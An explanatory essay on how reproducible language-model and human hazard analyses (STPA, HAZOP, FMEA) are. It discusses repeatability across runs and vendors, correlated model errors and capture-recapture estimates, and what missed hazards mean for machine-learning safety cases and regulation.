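An engineer can simply ask a model to list a system's hazards, but researchers tend to split the job into steps. Liang and Sin's HAZOP workflow generates deviations, causes, consequences, safeguards and recommendations. In *AI-assisted HAZOP*, Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) also gave their model worked examples and had system experts review its draft for a portable water production system. For FMEA, the user asks for a list of failures and the three ratings for each.

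*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for STPA that divides the work between a language model and ordinary software. The model writes the losses, the hazards and the control structure from a short description of the system. The software then creates four empty slots for every command, one for each way a command can be unsafe. The model must fill each slot with an unsafe control action (UCA) or explain why none applies. For each UCA, the software opens a slot for a safety constraint, a rule that would prevent the action.

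The software therefore guarantees that the model considers every slot and that every UCA has a constraint. In one analysis by Claude Opus 4.8, all 156 slots held a UCA, and each UCA was linked to a hazard and a constraint. But the model decided which commands existed and whether each slot described a real danger, so filling every slot does not prove that the analysis was thorough. The model never answered "not applicable", which could mean that it was careful or that it invented problems.

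A language model can draft different hazard analyses of the same system. It writes by calculating a probability for each possible next word and picking one. The "temperature" setting controls how often it picks a less likely word, and a "seed" fixes the random choices so that a later run can repeat them. At temperature 0, the model should always pick the most likely word. But *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026), on removing patients' details from medical notes, reports variation between runs at temperature 0 and attributes it to the provider's infrastructure. Changing the prompt, model version, vendor or system description can also change the result.

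### Five vendors and three systems

Tetteh and colleagues used models from five vendors to analyze an emergency braking system, a medical infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing. Every model had the same instructions and seed, and a temperature of 0. The table gives averages for each system. The number of commands is the number of unsafe control actions (UCAs) divided by four.

| Model | Commands | UCAs | Safety constraints |
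|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11 | 45 | 35 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16 | 63 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23 | 91 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25 | 101 | 98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46 | 183 | 177 |

Each model's total UCA count over the three systems is a multiple of four and exceeds its number of constraints, so the counts appear to include slots the model marked "not applicable". If so, the fourfold spread in UCAs comes entirely from differences between the control structures. Human STPA teams can also differ in the control structures they draw.

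Claude Sonnet 4's longer list may include commands that GPT-4o missed, or it may split one command into several. No safety engineers independently analysed the same systems, so the experiment cannot show which explanation is right or whether human teams would have differed less. All five models are also much less capable than the best models now available.

The vendors' models agreed better on losses, the first step of STPA. The four lists that Tetteh and colleagues print contain between 7 and 13 losses for the braking system. All four include death or injury in a collision, property damage and environmental harm. Three also include harm from unwanted braking, such as a rear-end collision, and the general entry for collisions in Llama's list would cover it. Agreement is easy here, as it was for the worst accidents in the ammonia benchmark, because most people could list the main losses from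 a car crash without knowing anything about the system's design.

### Stable counts and unstable content

Tetteh and colleagues tested repeatability by rerunning the analyses with two more seeds for every model except GPT-4o. The standard deviation of the UCA count was at most 12% of the mean in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and system. For the braking system, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 152 UCAs with a standard deviation of 4, about the difference that one command more or less would make, and Gemini 2.5 Flash returned 112 every time.

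Stable counts do not show that the content was stable, since two runs could each return 152 UCAs and have none in common. The published figures include one rough check on content, which compares the themes that appeared in each run, using a fixed list of 29. Kappa for theme agreement was between 0.48 and 0.77 for three of the models and at least 0.95 for Gemini. Gemini's kappa of 0.95 for the infusion pump means that its text changed between runs while the count stayed at 120, so it was not exactly reproducible, although Tetteh and colleagues call it that.

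Tetteh and colleagues wrote the 29 themes as principles for their tool. Twenty-one concern good analysis, such as making every constraint measurable, and eight concern control of the tool itself, such as logging every call to the model. The researchers can include these principles in the prompt as instructions. They also had the tool run STPA on itself to see whether the analysis would produce the eight control principles.

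An early trial by Tetteh and colleagues, which used random sampling, seemed to show that stronger instructions led the analysis to cover more of the eight principles, with all eight covered only under the complete set of instructions. The result disappeared when they repeated the trial at temperature 0, where the analysis covered six principles with no instructions and three with the complete set. Over three seeds, the averages were 4.7 with no instructions and 3.0 with the complete set, so even the reversed pattern was partly noise.

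With the complete instructions, the number of unsafe control actions (UCAs) in the self-analysis varied by 2.4% between runs, compared with 18% without instructions. But agreement on themes was lower with the instructions (kappa = 0.54) than without them (kappa = 0.75). A company that checked only the number of UCAs would have thought that the instructions made the tool more repeatable.

The system description also affects the output. Tetteh and colleagues described the same components of their tool in 66, 227 and 490 words and got 60, 48 and 80 UCAs, respectively. Some of this variation may be chance, but two engineers who describe the same system differently to the same model should not expect the same list.

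Small changes in a prompt's wording can change a model's output even when repeated runs of the same prompt agree perfectly. *When Stability Fails* (2026) tested this on a different task, choosing genes from experimental data. For three models, when two runs used the same prompt, every gene in the shorter list also appeared in the longer one. When one run used a slightly reworded prompt, the share of the shorter list that appeared in the longer one was still 100% for Claude, but 85% for ChatGPT and 15% for Gemini.

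In the car industry, changing the prompt can lead models to assign safety requirements to fewer hazardous events. Wu and colleagues had nine models rate hazardous events from their industrial collection, with and without an instruction to write out their reasoning first. Of the events that experts had rated ASIL A, B or C, the models gave QM, the grade with no ISO 26262 requirements, to 14.9% without the instruction and 41.0% with it.

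### Matching text automatically

Each draft contains hundreds of UCAs, so researchers need software to match entries that mean the same thing. The first version of Tetteh and colleagues' tool compared identifiers, so it reported total disagreement when two models gave the same controller different names. The next version compared the words in each entry, ignoring common ones such as "the". It divided the number of words two entries shared by the total number of distinct words across the two, and paired entries that scored above 0.4.

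As a check, the researchers also matched entries using embeddings, which are numbers a model calculates from a sentence so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. The table shows the number of matches as a share of the entries in the longer list.

| Type of entry | Matched by words | Matched by embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | 26% | 87% |
| Hazards | 20% | 71% |
| Controllers | 75% | 79% |
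| UCAs | 22% | 75% |
| Safety constraints | 16% | 58% |

For everything except controllers, match rates were 43 to 61 percentage points lower with word matching than with embeddings. If the two lists are equally long, the match rates for unsafe control actions (UCAs) correspond to an overlap of 12% by words and 60% by embeddings. These figures come from two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, analysing the tool itself, so they do not show how well models from different vendors agree.

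The word-based figure is not a reliable lower bound, although Tetteh and colleagues treat it as one and treat the embedding-based figure as an upper bound. For example, two UCAs for the braking system might be "the controller gives the brake command when a pedestrian is in the path" and "the controller withholds the brake command when a pedestrian is in the path". They share five of seven distinct content words, a score of 0.71, so the software would match them although they are opposites. It would not match the second UCA with "the braking computer fails to slow the car for someone crossing the road", which means much the same but shares no content words with it.

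Embeddings can also produce false matches, because answers to the same prompt resemble one another even when their ideas differ. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that pairs of answers to open-ended writing prompts with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, where 1 is the maximum. Tetteh and colleagues accepted matches at 0.5. They used a different embedding model, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but 75% could easily be too high. Checking a sample of the matched pairs by hand would give a much better estimate.

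Researchers can also ask another model to judge the text. Tetteh and colleagues had GPT-4o check which of the 29 principles appeared in each self-analysis, and its answers agreed with those of a keyword scanner with a kappa of 0.39. This kappa measures agreement between two ways of scoring a text, not between two hazard analysts. GPT-4o had also written some of the analyses it was judging. Across five versions of the instructions, it found from 5 to all 21 of the principles of good analysis, while the scanner found 12 or 13 each time.

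Wu and colleagues checked their judge more carefully. The judge scored how well a model's text matched an expert's, and they compared 180 of its scores with scores from certified safety engineers. The rank correlation was between 0.81 and 0.95, depending on what was being scored. Rank correlation does not detect a constant gap between the judge's scores and the engineers'.

### Models compared with experts

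A model's worksheet can closely match the text of an expert one and still be a poor analysis. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave four models the same plant diagram and the same prompt. All four worksheets scored above 86% for similarity to an expert-prepared worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid, and the worksheets relied heavily on procedural safeguards. The gap probably arises because HAZOP worksheets use much the same vocabulary whether or not a scenario could happen.

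Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, used four models to look for failures in radiotherapy planning software that experts had analysed in earlier FMEAs. The models proposed 190 failures. The team rejected 44 as irrelevant or not meaningful and removed 67 as duplicates, leaving 79 that were not in the earlier analyses. The most serious was staff skipping their own checks because they assume the software has already done them.

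This is good evidence that models can add to a human list, but weak evidence about agreement. Each team member chose a model and wrote their own prompts, so a difference between two lists could come from the person or the model. The final list also omits failures already in the earlier FMEAs, so it cannot show how many of the experts' failures the models missed.

The models gave the 79 failures an average risk priority number (RPN) of 110, while the experts' average was 36. The models rated the failures as more severe and harder to detect than the experts did. Part of the gap arose because the team kept the higher RPN whenever models had proposed the same failure with different scores. Only three of the 79 failures had expert RPNs above 125, the threshold from an earlier study.

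Other comparisons found weaknesses shared by several models. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) reports that ChatGPT and Gemini both failed to follow up on their own earlier outputs, which is a serious problem in STPA because each step builds on the last. In the automotive ratings, models often misjudged controllability, and the best of the nine had a macro-F1 of only 0.26 for the ASIL.

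### Repeatable and wrong

A fixed seed makes a model repeat its random choices, so if the first analysis misses a hazard, the second will miss it too. Iqbal (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, tested five models on 60 scenarios with readings from physical sensors, using 1,800 calls at temperature 0. When one sensor crossed its safety limit, the models were right at least 97.5% of the time. When several readings were high at once but each was still below its own limit, all five consistently failed to give a precautionary warning. Agreement between runs and between vendors would have looked excellent even though every model missed the same kind of hazard.

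Shared errors are also common in other fields. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from three vendors, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters.

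Evidence from open-ended tasks, which are closer to hazard identification, is more disputed. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that 25 models gave strikingly similar answers to creative prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues object that nobody measured how similar people's answers would have been. In their own results, however, 15 models wrote 750 metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the metaphors compared it to a river. The rest were scattered over many less common ideas.

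A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. Voting would work even less well for hazard lists, because it would delete any hazard that only one model found. Combining the lists keeps those hazards, though engineers then have to remove more false entries.

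### Why ten runs are not ten teams

If a fixed seed makes two runs identical, a capture-recapture estimate will suggest that they missed nothing, whatever the model left out.

Random sampling avoids identical lists but does not make the runs independent teams. Suppose a system has 100 hazards, a model can list only 60 of them, and each run lists each of those 60 with a probability of 80%. On average, each run lists 48 hazards and two runs share 38.4, so the estimated total is 48 × 48 / 38.4 = 60. This estimate matches the number of hazards the model can list but is 40 below the system's total.

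*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) reports a very similar result. The researchers asked a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, 3,000 times to name 50 human diseases. Its answers included 763 distinct diseases that appeared in a medical database, and a related statistical method estimated that more runs would add none. The researchers used the method properly, to measure what the model knows. But a safety engineer who took the same estimate as the number of diseases that exist would be badly wrong, because the database contains 11,872.

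An estimate based on two runs can even be too low for what the same model would report over more runs. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes ten identical runs of a model searching for bugs in an image-processing library. Each run reported between 125 and 147 possible bugs, and a second run added 32 new ones on average. If a typical run reported 136, two runs would share 104, and the capture-recapture estimate of the total would be about 178. But three runs together found 75.8% of what all ten found, which implies that the ten runs reported about 245 distinct possible bugs.

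The estimate is too low because some findings come up in almost every run and others only occasionally. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) shows this pattern for security flaws in code. Of the models' findings that Snyk's own scanner also reports, 85% appeared in all five runs. Only 14% of their other findings did, and half appeared in just one run. Some of those may be false alarms, and others may be real flaws that the scanner missed. In a hazard analysis, a second or third run therefore helps find more candidate hazards, but engineers still have to check them.

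A human team and a model are probably more independent of each other than two runs of one model, though the model may have learned from the same published analyses as the team. The team would have to finish its own list before seeing the model's. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) proposes instead that a model draft much of an STPA while people oversee the critical steps. This could save a good deal of expert time. But if two teams each correct the same draft, both may well miss a hazard that the draft omits, so their agreement would be weak evidence that the list is complete.

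## What low reproducibility means for assuring machine-learning systems

Any hazard missing from a machine-learning system's hazard list will also be missing from its safety case, whether a team wrote the list or corrected a model's draft. If nobody thought that a pedestrian detector might mistake a face on a bus advertisement for a person and make the car brake in traffic, the company may never test for such errors, and a reviewer who checks each step of the safety argument will find no gap.

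Another team might have listed that hazard and missed a different one. The same detector, with the same test results, could therefore have two safety cases that are each soundly argued but incomplete.

### Where the hazard list enters the argument

AMLAS is a method from the University of York for writing the safety case of a learned component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages, which run from scope and requirements through data, training and verification to deployment. The method's home page, *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Centre for Assuring Autonomy), lists published examples, including one for a component that helps a car brake for pedestrians.

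Engineers identify the hazards before the method's first stage, and Paterson and colleagues treat that work as outside the method. The top claim in the safety case is that the component satisfies its safety requirements in a defined environment. The argument relies on the assumption that the system safety process has identified those requirements, but does not support it, so a missing hazard goes unnoticed there.

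The paper's worked example is a stop-sign detector. The engineers consider what could go wrong on the road and arrive at three requirements. The detector must find any stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of video frames, report a nonexistent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. They then turn these requirements into a single target score for the model that combines missed, false and misplaced detections.

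A different team that had not thought of misplaced signs would have had no reason to write the 1.2-metre requirement. Its engineers could then have accepted a looser match between a detection and the real sign, and a detector that stops cars on a motorway because of a sign on the exit road might have passed every test.

AMLAS includes a check on the requirements, either by expert review or by simulating a vehicle that meets them. Simulation could expose a missed hazard if the vehicle crashes while meeting every requirement, but only in a scenario that somebody chose to simulate.

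The car industry's guidance makes a similar division. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers the assurance argument, the safety analysis of the AI system and measures during operation. It leaves hazard analysis and risk analysis to ISO 26262 and two other standards, so any rule that a second team must repeat the vehicle's hazard analysis would have to come from those three.

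The European Commission's *Article 9* gives the EU AI Act's risk-management rules, as they stood in July 2026, for "high-risk" AI systems such as software that screens job applicants. Providers must identify "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights, reduce the remaining risk from each hazard to an acceptable level, and repeat the process throughout the system's life. The article does not require a second, independent analysis.

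A second list could still matter under such a rule, because a provider would find it hard to argue that nobody could reasonably have foreseen a hazard that competent people had listed from the same documents. That is a good reason to commission a second list, but it might also deter a company worried about liability.

### Why learned components may widen disagreement

Most of the evidence on agreement between teams comes from chemical plants, hospitals and conventional vehicles. No published study appears to have compared the hazard lists that independent teams made for the same machine-learning system. The groups that rated the driverless pod, for instance, got the list of its hazards from the researchers. The claim that teams analysing machine-learning systems would disagree at least as much as other teams is therefore an inference.

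Johnson and Heidari (2023) came fairly close to the missing study in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*. They put 38 students into teams of three or four and gave each team one of two imagined products, a general video chatbot or one that interviews job applicants. Each team had one 80-minute class to complete one of three published assessment forms, from Microsoft, the Canadian government and a US government council.

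The forms influenced which harms the students named. Five students who had used Microsoft's form later listed stereotyping among their main concerns, and none who had used the other forms did. Several who had used the American form mentioned children, which only that form asks about. Half of all the students changed their minds about which value was most urgent.

The 10 to 12 teams were divided among six combinations of form and product, an average of about two teams per combination. Johnson and Heidari compared individual answers before and after the exercise but did not compare the teams' completed forms, so the overlap between teams is unknown. The students were also less expert than a working safety team and had much less time.

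One reason to expect wide disagreement is that developers typically define what a learned component should do with examples instead of a detailed specification, as Paterson and colleagues explain. A HAZOP team needs an intention to which it can apply its guidewords, and "detect pedestrians" leaves open whether a child on a scooter or a person lying in the road counts. Hawkins and Shahbeigi (2025) similarly warn in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* that traditional approaches to safety requirements may not suit machine learning well.

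Analysts also have to decide whether the training process is part of the system. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) compares ordinary STPA with DeepSTPA, a version that adds the development process and the component's finer functions to the control structure. DeepSTPA took longer but found hazards that ordinary STPA missed. The same paper proposed DeepSTPA, so the comparison is not independent, but the result is plausible because a team that includes only the finished car in its control structure has no command such as "release the retrained model" to analyse.

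Operating conditions are another source of variation. For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues list four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. That makes 1,728 combinations. A team that also thought of falling snow, at four levels, would have 6,912. Paterson and colleagues note that researchers are still working on how to show that a description of operating conditions is complete.

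People may also disagree about what counts as harm. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI responses about mental health. The intraclass correlation for a single rater was 0.27, so differences between the responses explained only about a quarter of the variation in scores. The correlation was lowest, at 0.09, for boundaries and ethical disclaimers. The experts disagreed about what such software should do, and more training in the rating scale would probably not have resolved that. Averaging the three raters' scores raises the correlation to about 0.53, but when raters hold opposed views, the average may not represent any of them.

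However, experts sometimes agree on sensitive subjects. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) reports a reliability of 0.77 among six clinicians who used a structured rubric to rate 90 simulated conversations. Their question was narrower, which may explain much of the difference. Both results come from rating existing text, and teams that have to think of the harms themselves could agree less.

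Finally, machine-learning systems have little failure history to learn from, and the existing records are hard to compare. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) draws on nearly half a million model cards, the documents that developers publish alongside their models. It compares the risks in them with risks that researchers describe and harms reported in the news. The three sources overlap only partly, and there is no standard way to report a risk. One broad risk, such as "bias", can lead to many specific harms, and the defence auditors had the most trouble with this kind of one-to-many match.

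Some learned components could be easier for analysts to agree on. An object detector can miss an object, report one that is not there, put it in the wrong place or give it the wrong label. Two teams would probably both list these four errors, much as the benchmark teams all listed large ammonia releases. They would be more likely to disagree about when the errors happen and which lead to harm. A general-purpose chatbot has no such short list, so teams could disagree even about which errors are possible.

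### Two teams and one pedestrian detector

Suppose two teams analyse a pedestrian detector with the same boundary, documents and level of detail. Team 1 lists 24 hazards, team 2 lists 30, and 12 are on both lists. Together they found 24 + 30 − 12 = 42 distinct hazards, so the overlap is 12/42, or 29%. The capture-recapture estimate of the total is 24 × 30 / 12 = 60, which suggests that neither team found the other 18.

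If all 42 entries are real hazards, team 1 missed at least 18 and team 2 missed at least 12. A safety case based on team 1's list would then have omitted at least 18 hazards, and the assumption that the company had identified every requirement would have been false.

The pooled list supports the claim that two teams found 42 hazards and that the company has controlled each one, provided it has evidence for each. It does not support the claim that the company has found all the hazards, and the estimate is evidence against that claim. In AMLAS, this information can go in a "confidence argument", which Paterson and colleagues suggest a company may add. It addresses whether the documents behind the main claim, including the list of safety requirements, are good enough.

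The estimate of 18 missed hazards is very uncertain. Webster and Kemp's formula gives a mean of about 25, with a standard deviation of about 14. The estimate also depends on how the hazards were matched. If an auditor rejected three of the 12 matches, the estimated total would rise from 60 to 80.

Dependence between the teams could matter even more. Team 2 found 12 of the 24 hazards on team 1's list, or 50%, and 18 that team 1 had missed. If team 2 also found half of all the hazards team 1 missed, there were 36 of those, and neither team found the other 18.

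But team 2 may have been more likely to find the hazards that team 1 also found. Let *k* be the ratio between the two rates. Team 2 then found the hazards missing from team 1's list at a rate of 50%/*k*, so there were 36*k* of them, and

hazards missed by both = 36*k* − 18

| *k* | Missed by both | Total | Share on the pooled list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 42 | 100% |
| 0.75 | 9 | 51 | 82% |
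| 1 (independent) | 18 | 60 | 70% |
| 1.5 | 36 | 78 | 54% |
| 2 | 54 | 96 | 44% |

The ratio is probably above 1 if the teams share training or sources, or if some hazards are easier to find than others. It could be below 1 if the teams have different specialities, such as camera software and pedestrian behaviour.

The two lists are identical in every row of the table, so the company cannot work out *k* from them. The company would be claiming more than it knows if its safety case reported "an estimated 60 hazards, of which we have found 70%". It would be better to give the 42 hazards, explain how the teams were chosen, and state how the estimate changes if the teams were not independent. For most pairs of teams in the same industry, *k* seems more likely to be above 1 than below it.

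### A second team and a record of the disagreements

In the example, the second team adds 18 hazards to the first team's 24, a large gain if the entries are real. Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014), in *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, suggest that several analyses by people of varied backgrounds might be a cost-effective way to learn about a system's safety, though they do not present this as a finding.

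The right second team depends on what the company wants to learn. A team with the same mix of professions and the same method is a fair test of whether the company's process is reproducible. A team with a different background will probably find more new hazards, but low overlap with its list is weaker evidence about the process. Either team could stop after listing hazards, without rating them or writing requirements, which would take much less work than a full second analysis.

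The company can then publish the disagreements along with the pooled list. For each hazard that only one team found, it could state whether the other team had rejected it or never considered it, and what the company decided. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes generic templates for "argument defeaters", reasons an argument might fail. A hazard that only one team found fits this form well, because the company has to answer the objection where a reviewer can see it.

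Rae and colleagues also consider good records important. They grade quantitative risk assessments on a maturity scale, and the lowest level, "unrepeatable", is for assessments whose records do not allow a reader to reconstruct the work. In their view, a competent engineer can safely use a flawed but fully documented assessment for some purposes, but nobody can safely use a poorly documented one. A record of disagreements is still weak in one respect, because the company decides what goes into it.

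### Ranges instead of single severity scores

If one team rates a braking failure ASIL B and another rates it ASIL C, the safety case could give the rating as "ASIL B to C" so that readers know it depended on who did the rating. If the range is as wide as it was for the driverless pod, the teams probably imagined different events and need to describe the event more precisely before anyone uses the rating.

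Engineers still have to develop the system to one grade, and the cautious choice is the less favourable end of the range. The assessors in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* similarly gave unclear cases the lower of the possible scores when they rated the strength of security controls.

Always taking the worst rating encourages companies to consult fewer teams. Suppose each team independently has a 20% chance of rating a hazard ASIL C or above. The chance that at least one team does so is 36% with two teams and 67% with five. A company that consults more teams is therefore more likely to face stricter requirements for the same product. A regulator could remove this incentive by fixing the number of teams in advance.

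A severity range from two teams is likely to be narrower than one from ten teams. It gives a minimum for how much analysts disagree, and the true severity may fall outside it.

### Whether reviewers agree

Independent review costs less than a second analysis. Rosqvist (2003), in *On the use of expert judgement in the qualification of risk assessment*, argues that reviewers should have no vested interest in the assessment and should be funded separately from the project. The reviewers answer yes-or-no questions about the assessment. If they cannot agree on an answer, the report may not be detailed enough.

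For hazard identification, Rosqvist's reviewers check whether the analysts adequately sought comments from experts and affected people on whether the hazard list was complete. This question is about procedure, so reviewers could all answer "yes" without looking for a missing hazard themselves.

Reviewers may also differ as much as analysts do. Rouhiainen (1990), in *The quality assessment of safety analysis*, tested this for a checklist-based review method by having assessors examine the same safety analysis independently. Rouhiainen also compared the deficiencies the method revealed with critical incidents and accidents in the activity analysed. Rouhiainen (1993), in *Importance of the quality management of safety analysis*, used the method to judge four safety analyses against operational experience and identified some typical problems.

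Rouhiainen concluded that the method can reveal deficiencies in an analysis, but presented the results only as a basis for further research because time and resources were limited. This conclusion concerns the method's validity, and two reviewers could each find real deficiencies but have few in common. A company that relies on one reviewer therefore faces much the same problem as one that relies on one team.

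Reading the hazard log first may make reviewers less likely to notice missing hazards, since people who saw a shortened fault tree largely failed to notice what was missing from it. As a simple precaution, each reviewer can write down ten hazards before opening the log and then count how many are in it. If only four are there, the log is probably far from complete, but finding all ten doesn't show that it is complete, because the reviewer may have thought only of the obvious ones.

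### Monitoring after release

Of these remedies, only monitoring can reveal a hazard that nobody thought of. Article 9 requires providers to evaluate further risks using data collected after the system goes on the market. ISO's guidance covers field data, periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument, and re-approval after retraining. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* found gaps between developers' lists and reported harms, which also suggests that experience in use would add to those lists.

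How quickly an unlisted hazard comes to light depends on how common it is and how many systems are in use. Suppose such a hazard causes one collision every 10 million kilometres. A company that tests its cars for a million kilometres has about a 90% chance of seeing no such collision. After release, 10,000 cars that each cover 15,000 kilometres a year would have about 15 in the first year. The company would very probably learn of the hazard, but only after people had been hit. Recording near misses, such as sudden braking by the driver, could reveal it earlier.

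Monitoring a single plant is close to useless for testing predictions about rare accidents. Rae and colleagues point out that if analysts predict one accident in a million years, forty years without one is negligible evidence that they were right. Even if the true rate were one in a thousand years, the plant would have a 96% chance of going forty years without an accident.

Retraining a learned system weakens the evidence from monitoring it. A new version of the detector may fail in situations that the old one handled well, so the old version's accident-free record is only partial evidence that the new one is safe.

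### Whether reproducibility is the right test

People who think an unreproducible analysis cannot support an assurance claim have a strong argument that does not depend on knowing the true hazards. If two teams use the same process and their lists of real hazards differ, the process has failed at least once in two attempts. A regulator who receives only one list cannot tell whether it came from a failed attempt.

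Rae and colleagues also argue that a method for making numerical risk estimates cannot be accurate unless it is precise, and cannot be precise unless different people who use it get similar results. They give the example of an aircraft system that must not fail dangerously more than once in a million flight hours. If analysts estimate the rate at 0.8 per million hours, an error of more than 0.2 could mean that the system misses its target. Different teams' estimates in benchmark exercises such as ASSURANCE differed by far more than that, so Rae and colleagues conclude that such estimates are not accurate enough to support the claims based on them.

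Schmidt and Herbig reject this standard for HAZOP, calling it a common misunderstanding that HAZOPs are objective studies which different teams would repeat with the same results. They value a HAZOP for the discipline it imposes on the team and the way it documents the team's subjective judgements. *Are your credits worthy*, a paper on process safety, also treats it as normal that two hazard analyses are rarely the same, but adds that employers must do everything they can to ensure that the team has identified the hazards.

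A hazard analysis is meant to make the system safer, and a second team that returned the same 24 hazards as the first would not have made it any safer. Rae and colleagues accept that several very different assessments of one system could each provide useful information, even if their overall risk estimates varied wildly. A rule that rewarded agreement could also do harm, because companies could satisfy it by giving every team the same template or the same model's draft.

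But varied viewpoints help only if a company obtains more than one, and most companies do not. The claim that the analysis is useful is also largely untested. Rae and colleagues found this claim plausible for quantitative risk assessment, but found no controlled comparison to support practitioners' belief that the numbers made the work more valuable. Schmidt and Herbig recommend ways for analysts to find the same hazards more often in identical plants, so they do not treat disagreement as harmless.

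Much of the dispute therefore depends on what the company claims in its safety case. If it claims to have identified all the hazards of its pedestrian detector, reproducibility is a fair test, and a second list with 18 new hazards is enough to reject the claim. If it claims only to have controlled 42 hazards and describes how it looked for others, low overlap between the lists does not refute the claim. The regulator then has to decide whether to allow a detector on the road with an unknown number of unlisted hazards, and a disciplined, well-documented analysis is not enough to settle that question.
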